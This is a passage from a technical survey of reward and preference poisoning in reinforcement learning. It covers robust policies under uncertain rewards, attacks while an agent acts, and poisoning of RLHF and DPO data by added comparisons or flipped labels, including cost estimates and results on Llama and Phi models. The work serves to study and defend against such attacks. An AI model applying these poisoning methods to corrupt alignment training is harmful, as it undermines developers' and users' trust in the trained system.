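If both players move at once, the leader plays "up" because it is always better, the follower plays "left", and each earns 1. If the leader instead commits to choosing "up" or "down" with equal probability, "left" and "right" are equally good for the follower. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, it plays "right" and the leader earns 2.5 on average. For one-shot games with two players, linear programming finds the best commitment in polynomial time.

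With several states, the problem becomes NP-hard if the leader's action can depend only on the current state. Letchford and colleagues prove this with a 3-SAT construction in which the leader must commit to one value for each variable. The proof relies on the restriction to the current state, because a leader that remembered which clause the play came from could treat a variable as true for one clause and false for another.

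The construction by Mohammadi and colleagues also relies on a peer without memory. A peer that remembered the previous state could force the target policy for any formula, even an unsatisfiable one, by giving the learner 1 + K in a value state after the "true" literal and −K after the "false" one. Letchford and colleagues extend their result to leaders that remember a fixed number of steps by inserting enough empty states for the leader to forget the clause. The same change would work for the peer.

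For a leader with unlimited memory, Letchford and colleagues reduce from knapsack instead. The follower first chooses between a fixed loss of W and a lottery over items. When the lottery selects an item, the follower can accept a loss that depends on the item's weight, which gives the leader a reward that depends on the item's value. The follower accepts only if the leader has committed to imposing an equal loss if the follower refuses. If the leader does this for items whose total weight exceeds W, the lottery becomes worse for the follower than the fixed loss, so the leader has to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight is at most W.

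If the leader has unlimited memory and can also signal its coming actions to the follower, an existing algorithm, adapted by Letchford and colleagues, approximates the best commitment to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time. For the case without signals, *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) uses a mixed integer program to approximate the best commitment, and illustrates it with a patrolling problem. For games that unfold as a finite sequence of moves, Bosansky, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) give efficient algorithms for some classes of game and hardness results for others.

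In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a leader who influences the follower by committing both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. They consider one-shot games, including ones where players have private information, and again find that some versions of the problem can be solved in polynomial time while others are hard.

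## Worst-case policies when the true reward is uncertain

A defender who holds rewards that someone has tampered with must choose a policy without knowing the true reward function. The defender may know only that the attacker could have changed the rewards by at most a certain amount. The true reward function then lies in some set 𝓡, and the defender wants a policy that does well for every reward function in 𝓡. Whether such a policy is easy to find depends mainly on how "does well" is defined.

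### Maximising the worst-case score

The most cautious defender maximises the lowest score that any reward function in 𝓡 could give:

maximise over ψ the minimum over R in 𝓡 of Σ ψ(s, a)·R(s, a).

The transitions are known and fixed, so the defender can choose the occupancy measure ψ directly, subject to the linear flow equations. For each fixed reward function R, the score is linear in ψ, so the worst-case score is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave. Maximising it is a convex optimisation problem, which is easy as long as the defender can find the worst reward function for a given policy.

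If a finite list of linear inequalities defines 𝓡, the whole problem is one linear program. Write the inequalities as C·R ≥ d, with one row per inequality. Suppose the defender multiplies each inequality by a weight y ≥ 0 and adds them up. If the combined left side equals the score, which means Cᵀy = ψ, then the score is at least d·y for every R in 𝓡. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the best bound of this kind is exact. The defender can therefore replace the inner minimum and solve

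maximise d·y over ψ and y
subject to Cᵀy = ψ, y ≥ 0 and the flow equations for ψ.

With 20 states, 5 actions and an upper and lower limit on every reward, this program has 300 variables.

For example, a state might have two actions, a and b, whose rewards each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at least 1. Always choosing a guarantees only a score of 0, and so does always choosing b. Choosing each half the time guarantees 0.5, because the score is then half of a sum that is at least 1. If the defender knew only the limits on each reward, the worst case for any policy would be every reward at its lower limit, so the defender would solve an ordinary MDP with those rewards.

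The set can also be a ball. If the attacker's change had a Euclidean length of at most α, the worst true reward for a given policy lowers each reward in proportion to how often the policy collects it. The worst-case score is then

ρ(π, R̂) − α·‖ψ‖₂.

The penalty is smaller for policies that spread their time over more state-action pairs. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) studies this connection between uncertain rewards and a penalty on visit frequencies. Suppose two actions in a single state have observed rewards of 1 and 0.8, and α is 0.5. Always taking the first action guarantees 0.5, while taking it about 65% of the time guarantees 0.56.

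### Policies that may not randomise

These programs rely on randomised policies, because the occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not form a convex set. Some organisations cannot use a randomised policy, and for them the problem can be much harder.

In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study a model in which at most k rewards may drop, each to a known lower value. Mannor, Mebel and Xu had introduced this model as "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice" and shown how to find the best randomised policy in polynomial time. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only one reward can drop and the learner makes only one real choice.

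The proof starts from 3-partition, which asks whether 3n numbers can be split into n groups with equal sums. The learner moves at random to a state for one of the numbers, with probability proportional to that number. It then picks one of n final states, each with a reward of 1, and one of these rewards may drop to 0. The worst-case score is therefore 1 minus the largest probability of reaching any one final state. A deterministic policy reaches the ideal value of 1 − 1/n only if it splits the numbers evenly. With the numbers 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 and two final states, it can send 5, 4 and 3 to each and score 0.5. With 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 and 3, the best split is 13 against 11, which gives 11/24, or 0.458. A randomised policy that picks each final state with equal probability guarantees 0.5 in both cases.

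Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke give a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees almost a fifth of the best worst-case score when there is one real choice. For longer problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of that score unless P = NP.

### Minimax regret

Maximising the worst-case score can make a defender overcautious. Suppose a safe action has a reward of 0.4 and a risky one has an unknown reward between 0.3 and 1. The defender never takes the risky action because its worst case is lower, even though it would earn at most 0.1 less than the safe one and could earn up to 0.6 more.

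An alternative is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible score under the true reward and the chosen policy's score.

| Policy | Worst-case score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Always risky | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Risky with probability 6/7 | 0.314 | 0.086 |

The last policy minimises the largest regret. If the risky reward is 1, the learner loses 0.6 with probability 1/7. If it is 0.3, the learner loses 0.1 with probability 6/7. The expected loss is about 0.086 in either case.

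For a given policy, the largest regret is

max over R in 𝓡 of [ max over ψ′ of Σ ψ′(s, a)·R(s, a) − Σ ψ(s, a)·R(s, a) ].

The first term inside the brackets is a maximum of linear functions of R, so it is convex in R. To find the worst case, the defender therefore has to maximise a convex function, which can have many local maxima. The highest value occurs at a corner of 𝓡, but a set defined by a short list of inequalities can have exponentially many corners. For example, setting lower and upper limits on each of 100 rewards gives 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

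*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) credits Xu and Mannor (2009) with proving that finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. The hardness can be shown by a short reduction from partition, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers b₁, …, bₙ can be split into two groups with equal sums.

Suppose the learner moves at random to one of n states, where going left has a reward of xᵢ and going right has a reward of −xᵢ. The defender knows only that each xᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and that b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ = 0. Ignoring discounting, a learner who knew the rewards would score the average of the |xᵢ|. Without that knowledge, the defender can do no better than go left or right with equal probability, which scores 0. Any other policy would score 0 or less under at least one of x and −x, and both are possible. The minimax regret is therefore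 the largest possible average of the |xᵢ|. It equals 1 exactly when every xᵢ can be 1 or −1, which means that b₁, …, bₙ can be split into two groups with equal sums.

For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, the rewards can be 1, −1 and −1, so the minimax regret is 1. For 3, 2 and 2, the largest average comes from 1, −1 and −0.5, and the minimax regret is 0.83. The best worst-case score is 0 for both lists.

So far, the defender knows the best policy, and only the value of its regret is hard to compute. Adding a state makes the policy hard to find as well. The learner spends half its visits in the new state, where action P has a reward of λ and action Q a reward of 1 − λ, for an unknown λ between 0 and 1. The limits on the xᵢ become −λ and λ. Let M be the largest average of the |xᵢ| from before, and let p be the probability of taking P. The largest regret is (M + 1 − p)/2 at λ = 1 and p/2 at λ = 0. The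 defender makes these equal by setting p = (1 + M)/2. The best policy therefore takes P every time if and only if the numbers split evenly.

### When regret is easy to minimise

If the defender has a short list of possible reward functions instead of a list of inequalities, minimax regret is also easy to compute. The defender first solves the MDP for each reward function Rᵢ to find its best score ρᵢ*. A linear program then finds the ψ with the smallest δ such that ρᵢ* − Σ ψ(s, a)·Rᵢ(s, a) ≤ δ for every i.

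Separate limits on each reward also make some cases easy. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2014) studies problems in which a solution either contains an item or does not, such as finding a path through a network. The adversary does best by setting the rewards on its own path to their upper limits U and all others to their lower limits L. If the defender's randomised policy takes a link with probability p, the adversary gains U·(1 − p) by including that link and −L·p by leaving it out. The difference is U − p·(U − L), so the adversary looks for the best path with these numbers as rewards. This method applies to an MDP with deterministic transitions in which the learner never returns to a state. If the defender must pick a single path, the problem is NP-hard.

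This argument can fail when chance is involved, because two policies may then visit the same state with different probabilities, rather than each either visiting it or not. Mastin and colleagues cite a proof by Averbakh and Lebedev that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard for general linear programs with separate limits. That result does not settle the question for MDPs, whose linear programs have a special form.

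*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) solves the general problem by adding constraints one at a time. A linear program finds the best policy against a few possible reward functions. A mixed integer program, with one 0-or-1 variable per state-action pair, then finds the reward function that gives this policy the largest regret. If that regret exceeds the linear program's prediction, the new reward function is added to the linear program and the process repeats. In the paper's tests, the method needed few rounds, but each mixed integer program could take a long time. Dropping the integer requirement is faster and gives a lower bound on the minimax regret.

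Another approach lists every policy that is optimal for some possible reward function. These policies divide 𝓡 into regions with flat boundaries, one region per policy. Oh and Kim's algorithm starts in one region and crosses each boundary in turn until it has visited every region. Its running time grows linearly with the number of policies it finds, which made it orders of magnitude faster than the previous method in their experiments. But the number of policies can be exponential.

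A defender can also shrink 𝓡 by checking some of the rewards. Regan and Boutilier use the current minimax-regret policy to decide which reward to ask the user about, and ask questions such as "Is this reward at least 0.5?" Their method found near-optimal policies while many rewards were still known only roughly.

### Percentile criteria

A defender who can assign a probability to each reward function may accept a small risk of a bad outcome. Under a percentile criterion, the defender chooses the policy with the highest threshold v such that its score is at least v with probability, say, 90%. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) shows that some forms of this problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable.

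If the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the score of a policy is also Gaussian, because it is a weighted sum of the rewards. Its mean is ψ·m and its variance is ψᵀΣψ. The score that the policy reaches with 90% probability is therefore

ψ·m − 1.28·√(ψᵀΣψ).

This formula is concave in ψ, so the defender can maximise it with a convex program. The same holds for any probability of at least 50%. If the rewards are independent with equal standard deviations σ, it is the same as the formula for a ball of radius 1.28σ. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.39 gives a radius of 0.5, so a 90% guarantee leads to the same 65% mixture.

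*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) cites the same work by Delage and Mannor for the result that the problem is NP-hard for general distributions. The difficulty already appears with a list of equally likely reward functions. With 20 reward functions, a 90% guarantee lets the defender ignore any two, which gives 190 choices. With 200, the defender can ignore any 20, which gives about 1.6·10²⁷ choices. Each choice leads to a linear program, but the policies that reach a given score form a union of convex sets, as in admissible policy teaching.

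The defender can avoid this choice by maximising the average score over the worst 10% of outcomes. For a list of reward functions, this is a linear program. The average is never above the score reached with 90% probability, so it gives a valid but cautious guarantee.

### Uncertain transitions and rectangularity

Uncertain transitions are harder to handle than uncertain rewards because the score is not linear in the unknown transition probabilities. Attacks on the dynamics involve the same nonlinearity.

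Suppose a fixed policy has to pass two gates. The first opens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The chance of passing both is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at either end of the range and 0.25 in the middle, so even for one policy there are two local minima. When the probabilities in many states are linked like this, finding the worst case can be NP-hard. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the worst case is, in general, hard even to approximate.

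Rectangularity removes these links. An uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state-action pair independently, from a set 𝒫(s, a). The defender can then compute the best worst-case values by working with one state at a time:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′)·V(s′) ].

This works because the adversary can make the choice that hurts the learner most in every state at once. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem studied a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, under which the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked. The best policy may then have to randomise, but Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke report that it can still be found in polynomial time. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) reports that, for sets defined by linear inequalities,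 rectangular problems can be solved in polynomial time, while non-rectangular ones are NP-hard in general.

Rectangularity makes the defender more cautious than necessary. If the two gates were independent, each could open with probability 0.2, and the chance of passing both would fall to 0.04, a quarter of the true worst case. When only the rewards are uncertain, the defender doesn't have to accept this extra caution, because the linear program at the start of this section allows any linear links between rewards in different states, and such links only improve the guarantee.

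Even a short list of possible transition functions can make it NP-hard to minimise worst-case regret. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves this by a reduction from 3-SAT with one MDP per clause. All the MDPs share a state for each variable, where the learner chooses whether to make that variable true or false. In each MDP, the learner earns 1 as soon as an action makes the corresponding clause true, and otherwise moves on to the next variable. A policy has zero regret in every MDP exactly when its actions satisfy every clause. Its worst-case score is then also 1, so maximising the worst-case score is NP-hard too. With a short list of reward functions instead, both problems are linear programs.

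*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard even in (s, a)-rectangular problems where every uncertain transition has only two possible destinations. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) presented a dynamic program that they describe as exact when uncertainties are independent. An exact method need not run in polynomial time, and the hardness theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no exact method does so on all the problems the theorem covers.

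Recent work looks for sets that lead to less cautious policies than rectangular ones but are still tractable. In an r-rectangular set, the transitions are mixtures of r distributions, as in a linear MDP, and the adversary chooses each one independently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with two states, two actions and r = 1 in which the best policy has to change over time.

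*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that only rectangular sets allow state-by-state computation for all rewards. If rewards don't depend on the next state, some other sets allow it too, but the computation then gives the same values as it would for a larger, rectangular set. A defender who computes this way therefore gains nothing from using the less cautious sets.

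Other methods avoid dynamic programming. Kumar and colleagues limit the total change in transitions, measured by an Lp norm. They express the set of allowed transitions as a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, which lets them evaluate policies much faster than by brute force. For average-reward problems, *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that it is generally unclear whether any tractable dynamic program exists.

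### Attacks while the agent acts

An attacker may also interfere after training, while the agent follows a fixed policy. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can change the environment's state, what the agent observes, the action it takes and the reward it receives. At each point, the attacker can make only the changes on a permitted list, which might, for instance, exclude changes that would be detected. The attacker may want to minimise the agent's rewards or make its actions match a target policy as often as possible.

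Finding the best attack is easy because the agent's policy is fixed, so there is no policy-consistency constraint. The attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment and solve an enlarged MDP, whose states record the current time step's state, then its observation, action and reward as each occurs. With 20 states, 20 observations, 5 actions and 2 possible rewards, the enlarged MDP has at most 6,420 states. Its size is polynomial as long as the set of possible rewards is finite or the attacker cannot change rewards. If the attacker doesn't know the environment or the agent's policy, it can learn an attack by ordinary reinforcement learning.

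The defender has to choose a policy first, knowing that the attacker will respond to it. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, even approximately, if the attacker can change what the agent observes. They reduce from partially observable MDPs, in which an agent sees only an observation instead of the full state. For each state, they allow the attacker exactly one false observation, so the attacker has no decisions to make, but the agent still has to act without knowing the true state. If two states look identical and one requires going left while the other requires going right, no policy based only on the current observation can be right in both.

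The problem is therefore hard because of missing information, not the attacker's cleverness. It remains hard if the agent may use only the current observation, though the proof for this case relies on an approximation result for deterministic policies and a result on exact solutions for randomised policies.

If the agent always sees the true state, the defender's problem becomes much easier. The agent and the attacker then take turns, each knowing what the other has just done. Suppose the attacker wants to minimise the agent's score and can only replace action a in state s with some action from a set B(s, a). The agent's best worst-case value satisfies

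V(s) = max over a of min over a′ in B(s, a) of [ R(s, a′) + γ · Σ P(s, a′, s′)·V(s′) ].

With a finite number of steps, the defender can find a worst-case policy in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step. McMahan and colleagues show that this method still works if the attacker has goals of its own. The attacker sees the agent's action before responding, so randomising gives the agent no advantage, and the defender can try each action in turn. Committing to a policy in a general stochastic game is harder, partly because the players move at the same time.

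McMahan and colleagues give a polynomial-time result for the infinite-horizon case when the attacker only wants to minimise the agent's score. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick's standard algorithm for the turn-based games that arise here runs in polynomial time when the discount factor is treated as a constant.

Reward attacks mean something different here than in the rest of this section. The agent is scored on the rewards the attacker reports, so the defence protects the rewards the agent receives, not its performance under a hidden true reward.

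In an experiment on a 10 × 10 grid with lava, the agent's usual route to the goal scored 3 without an attack. The attacker could act only in two unmonitored corners. Changing the agent's observations there reduced the score to −100, and changing the agent's actions reduced it to −160. The defence algorithm found a route between the two corners that still scored 3, which was possible because the attacker could not act there. McMahan and colleagues warn that even an optimal defence may be of little use against an attacker with too much power.

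## What the results mean for learned rewards

The results so far concern reward functions that a person writes and an attacker can edit. Many systems instead learn their rewards from demonstrations of good behaviour or from people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. In these systems, an attacker can change only the data.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that explain an observed policy. It imposes the policy-consistency constraint with the demonstrator's policy as the single target. The possible rewards are the solutions of the linear inequalities mentioned earlier, from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

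In the earlier two-state example, "stay" gives z, "go" gives x and the absorbing state gives y. An observer who sees the learner stay can conclude only that z ≥ 0.5x + 0.5y. The true rewards (x, y, z) = (0, 0, 1) satisfy this condition, but so do (0, 0, 0), which make every policy optimal, and (−5, 3, 1).

An attacker picks the solution closest to the original rewards, but an observer has no original rewards to start from. Ng and Russell instead use a linear program to choose rewards that make the demonstrated actions beat the next-best ones by as much as possible, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute rewards.

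An attacker who can replace all the demonstrations only needs to demonstrate the target policy, so they have little to compute. It is harder to predict how the learned reward will affect behaviour in another environment. For example, a learner that could choose its starting state would start in s0 and collect 1 forever under the rewards (0, 0, 1), but would start in the absorbing state and collect 3 forever under (−5, 3, 1).

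Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this ambiguity as long as the environment stays the same. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy that collects as much of each feature as the expert does then gets the same score as the expert, whatever the weights are, so their method can match that score without recovering the expert's reward.

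For a new environment, a cautious designer could treat every reward function that fits the demonstrations as possible. Maximising the worst-case score is then useless because, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of −1 everywhere fits any demonstration and gives every policy the same score. Minimising the largest regret is more informative, but it is NP-hard in general when linear inequalities define the set of rewards.

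### Rewards fitted to comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers from a language model. A reward model learns to predict their choices, usually by assuming that a person prefers output y to output z with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))).

A reward difference of 1 means people choose the better output 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means they choose it 88% of the time. The learner then maximises the fitted reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the language model before this stage of training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

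An attacker who edits a table of rewards can set each entry separately, but editing a comparison affects the rewards of many outputs at once and can produce only rewards that the model can represent. The policy-consistency constraint applies to the fitted rewards, so the attacker has to predict both how the model will fit the data and how the learner will respond.

### Adding false comparisons

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who wants to add as few comparisons as possible to an existing data set. The paper assumes that rewards are linear in a set of features, that the attacker knows the environment and the learner, and that the attacker can create a pair of outputs with any desired difference in features. The last assumption is strong for text, because the attacker would have to find an answer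 with almost exactly the right internal representation.

If RLHF does not penalise departures from the reference policy, the target policy is deterministic and the neighbour policies are useful again. In an ergodic MDP, the fitted reward weights must satisfy one linear inequality per neighbour, so suitable weights are computationally easy to find. The remaining problem is to count the comparisons needed to produce those weights.

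Each comparison has a limited effect on the fitted reward. Let ω be the vector of fitted weights and λ the strength of a penalty on large weights. If the fitted reward favours the preferred output by a margin m, the comparison contributes m/(1 + eᵐ) to a sum that must equal λ‖ω‖². This contribution is never more than about 0.278, because a comparison that the model already predicts confidently has little further influence. With λ = 1 and no other data, producing weights of length 5 takes at least 90 comparisons (25/0.278). If a smaller margin is enough, the weights can be shorter and fewer comparisons are needed.

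When there are clean data, Nika and colleagues' upper bounds on the number of added comparisons grow in proportion to the size of the clean data set. Their published construction for RLHF without the penalty has a gap, because it adds comparisons only in the direction of the wanted weights, and these generally cannot cancel the influence of the clean data in other directions. Choosing different comparisons repairs the argument, and the number needed still grows at most in proportion to the size of the clean data set.

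When training penalises departures from the reference policy μ, the target policy π† can be stochastic, and comparing it with finitely many neighbours is no longer enough to show that it is optimal. But the reward function β·log(π†(a|s)/μ(a|s)), where β is the strength of the penalty, makes the target optimal. If the model's features can represent this function, the attacker doesn't have to search for a reward.

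For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which grows with the squared distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies. They conclude that DPO tends to resist attacks better than RLHF when the target is far from the reference policy. However, the lower bound subtracts the number of clean comparisons. For example, a bound of 74 with no clean data becomes negative with 1,000 clean comparisons, and a negative bound gives no information. The comparison with RLHF is therefore meaningful only for small data sets or very distant targets.

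### Changing labels

A malicious annotator may be able to change only the labels that record which output is better. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the attack that changes these labels least is a convex program if the model's features stay fixed during training and the attacker can set the probability of each label to any value between 0 and 1.

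The fitted reward depends on the labels only through a weighted sum of feature differences. For example, if there is one feature and three comparisons have differences of 1, 2 and 3, flipping the first two labels has the same effect on the fitted reward as flipping only the third. Starting from any successful attack, the attacker can therefore look for labels that require less tampering but leave these sums unchanged. This gives one equation per feature and one unknown per comparison. If tampering is measured by the total change in the probabilities, the search is a linear program.

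More comparisons per feature give the attacker more ways to produce the same reward. In tests on synthetic data, Kusaka and colleagues found that the attacker could do this with fewer changes to the data once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. Richer features increase the number of changes an attack needs, as long as training doesn't alter those features.

They also tested the method on openly available language models, starting from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make answers longer. Training changed the models' features, so the theory did not strictly apply.

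| Data set and model | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

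The savings were larger on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907. But the reduced attack on HH-RLHF also had a smaller effect on average, so some of the savings came from a weaker attack. The results for the two Llama models on HH-RLHF are also uncertain, because the effect of the original attack varied widely between runs. On a third data set, which had fewer training comparisons than features, the method produced no savings.

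If the attacker can only flip each label or leave it alone, the problem becomes combinatorial. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study this case for DPO with policies that depend on a fixed set of features. They show that flipping a label shifts the gradient of the training loss by a vector that doesn't depend on the current policy. The attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to a given total. They state that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general.

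For example, suppose there is one feature and all the comparisons push the policy in the same direction, with strengths 3, 2 and 1. If the attacker wants training to leave the reference policy unchanged, the strengths of the flipped comparisons must add up to the same total as the rest. Flipping the first label achieves this, since 3 = 2 + 1. For arbitrary strengths, finding which labels to flip is again the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

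With strengths 3, 2 and 2, no set of whole flips adds up to 3.5, which is half of the total. An attacker who controls probabilities can reach 3.5 by always flipping the 3 and flipping one of the 2s a quarter of the time, which adds 0.5. The easy problem therefore differs from the hard one much as knapsack with fractional items differs from knapsack with whole items.

The effect of rounding is also often small in practice. A linear program with d equations, and with each unknown limited to between 0 and 1, has an optimal solution with at most d fractional values. So with 100,000 comparisons and 100 features, at most 100 labels would need rounding. In Kusaka and colleagues' synthetic tests, rounding to whole labels changed the attack's effect by only around 10% when the data set was large enough. Rounding matters more when there are many features or when the attacker has to hit the target exactly.

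### Whether hardness protects a learner

Worst-case hardness does not show that the problem is hard for a particular MDP or set of comparisons. A cipher can rely on a hard problem because its designer generates keys at random, and almost every instance produced this way is believed to be hard. Nobody chooses MDPs or comparisons like this.

Yang and colleagues tested two heuristics on real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set. In one test, they chose 7 of 50 labels to flip and gave the heuristics only the resulting total. Both heuristics found all seven labels, one in 0.69 seconds and the other in 0.00014 seconds. The test is limited because a solution was certain to exist and there are only about 100 million ways to choose 7 labels out of 50. Still, it shows that some instances of an NP-hard attack problem are easy to solve.

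Hardness of approximation gives only slightly more protection, because an attacker who would accept several policies can still force any one of them. Suppose monitoring would detect any change larger than 10, and the smallest change that works is 6. Hardness helps the defender only if the attacker can't find a change of 10 or less that works. The defender usually can't compute the smallest change either, so it doesn't know how close the attacker is.

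In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) looked for attacks with a small enough budget instead of the best attack because, they noted, the best attack is hard to find even for small MDPs that the attacker knows completely. Their attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics. It relies on the learner being good at its task, because an algorithm that reliably finds good policies for the rewards it receives will also do so for false rewards.

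The attacks changed rewards in only a small fraction of training steps, and in most cases greatly reduced the performance of widely used deep learning algorithms on simulated control tasks. But the attacker only wanted the learner to perform badly, which is easier than forcing it to learn a particular policy. The earlier experiments by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues are better evidence on whether an attacker can do that, because they involved chosen target behaviours.

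Xu and colleagues also warn against trusting a defence just because an attack on it failed. They found that the attack used to test one earlier defence was weak, so the test could have given a false sense of security.

A lower bound that holds for any attack algorithm gives a defender better evidence. For DPO, Yang and colleagues prove that an attacker must flip at least ‖g‖/(2β) comparisons, where g is the gradient of the clean training loss at the target policy and β now scales the effect of each comparison. Because g is a sum over the whole data set, it grows in proportion to the number of clean comparisons if they consistently disagree with the target, and so does the number of flips needed. Yang and colleagues cite the upper bounds of Nika and colleagues as showing that an attacker needs many added comparisons, but those bounds are weaker evidence that clean data protect a learner.

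The number of flips an attacker needs also depends on the directions in which they shift the gradient. Suppose one flip can shift the gradient by at most 1 and the attacker needs a total shift of 10. If all the shifts point the same way, 10 flips may be enough. If they are all at right angles to each other, Yang and colleagues' bound requires at least 100. If the cosine of the angle between any two shifts is at most 0.2, it requires at least 21. These bounds are easy to compute, but each applies to one target policy, and an attacker may be satisfied with any of many harmful policies.

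### When polynomial time is still too long

Problems that can be solved in polynomial time can also be too large to solve in practice. The convex program for forcing one policy has a variable for every state-action pair. There are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹² possible states if each state is a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and about 10⁴⁷⁰ if each is a text of 100 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000. In both cases the program is too large to write down, even though the time needed to solve it is polynomial in the number of states.

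Xu and colleagues point out that attack problems for small MDPs grow with the number of states and actions, which is infinite in continuous control tasks. Some earlier attacks also needed at least as much computation as the learner.

Features can make the program manageable. Kusaka and colleagues' program for the largest model and data set has 160,800 unknowns and 5,120 equations, however many texts are possible. But the program's guarantee requires fixed features. If training changes them, several reward functions may fit the data equally well, and which one the learner finds can depend on its starting point and training algorithm. In the worst case for the defender, the attacker has to satisfy only one equation instead of one per feature. This can make the attack much easier, though Kusaka and colleagues consider this case too pessimistic to describe real training.

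The policy-consistency constraint also assumes that the learner finds an optimal policy for its rewards. A deep learner may not, so even an exact solution to the attacker's optimisation problem could fail. A learner may also settle on a bad policy before it has tried the better actions often enough, a weakness that Xu and colleagues' attacks exploit. The attacker or defender may therefore have to train the learner to find out which policy it adopts.

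### Limits on steps and on the size of changes

Limits on learning time are separate from limits on computation, as the earlier comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks by Zhang and colleagues showed. In one test on a chain of five states, the learner would normally walk right to a goal, but the attacker wanted it to walk left into a wall whenever it reached the leftmost state. The learner's table of action values disagreed with the target for about 9,430 steps on average under a fixed attack that could change each reward by up to 0.2, and for about 30 steps under an adaptive attack that could change each reward by up to 1.

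The larger limit explains only part of the difference, because raising it helped the best fixed attacks only slightly. At a limit of 0.1, however, adaptive attacks were no faster than fixed ones. On chains of 3 to 12 states with a generous limit, the time needed by the best fixed attack that Zhang and colleagues found grew roughly exponentially with chain length, while the adaptive attack's time grew linearly. For environments in general, they prove exponential time only as an upper bound, so a fixed attack need not always be this slow.

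Adaptive attacks also have limits. Each additional state in which the attacker wants a particular action multiplies the proven bound on the attack's time by the number of actions, |A|, divided by the learner's exploration rate. With two actions and an exploration rate of 10%, the bound grows by a factor of 20 per state.

The studies of poisoned comparisons by Nika, Kusaka, Yang and their colleagues all concern data sets that are complete before training starts. Their bounds do not cover an attacker who could label new comparisons between rounds of training and so might adapt to the current model.

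More computation or time won't help an attacker who can change each reward by only a very small amount. Zhang and colleagues show that the earlier limit on how far reward changes can move action values also holds, in the long run, when the changes vary from step to step. If no change exceeds Δ, the learner still finds the optimal policy as long as the best action's value in every state exceeds the next-best action's value by more than 2Δ/(1 − γ). They therefore suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. With γ = 0.9 and a gap of 0.2, the learner is safe from changes smaller than 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the same gap protects it only from changes smaller than 0.001.
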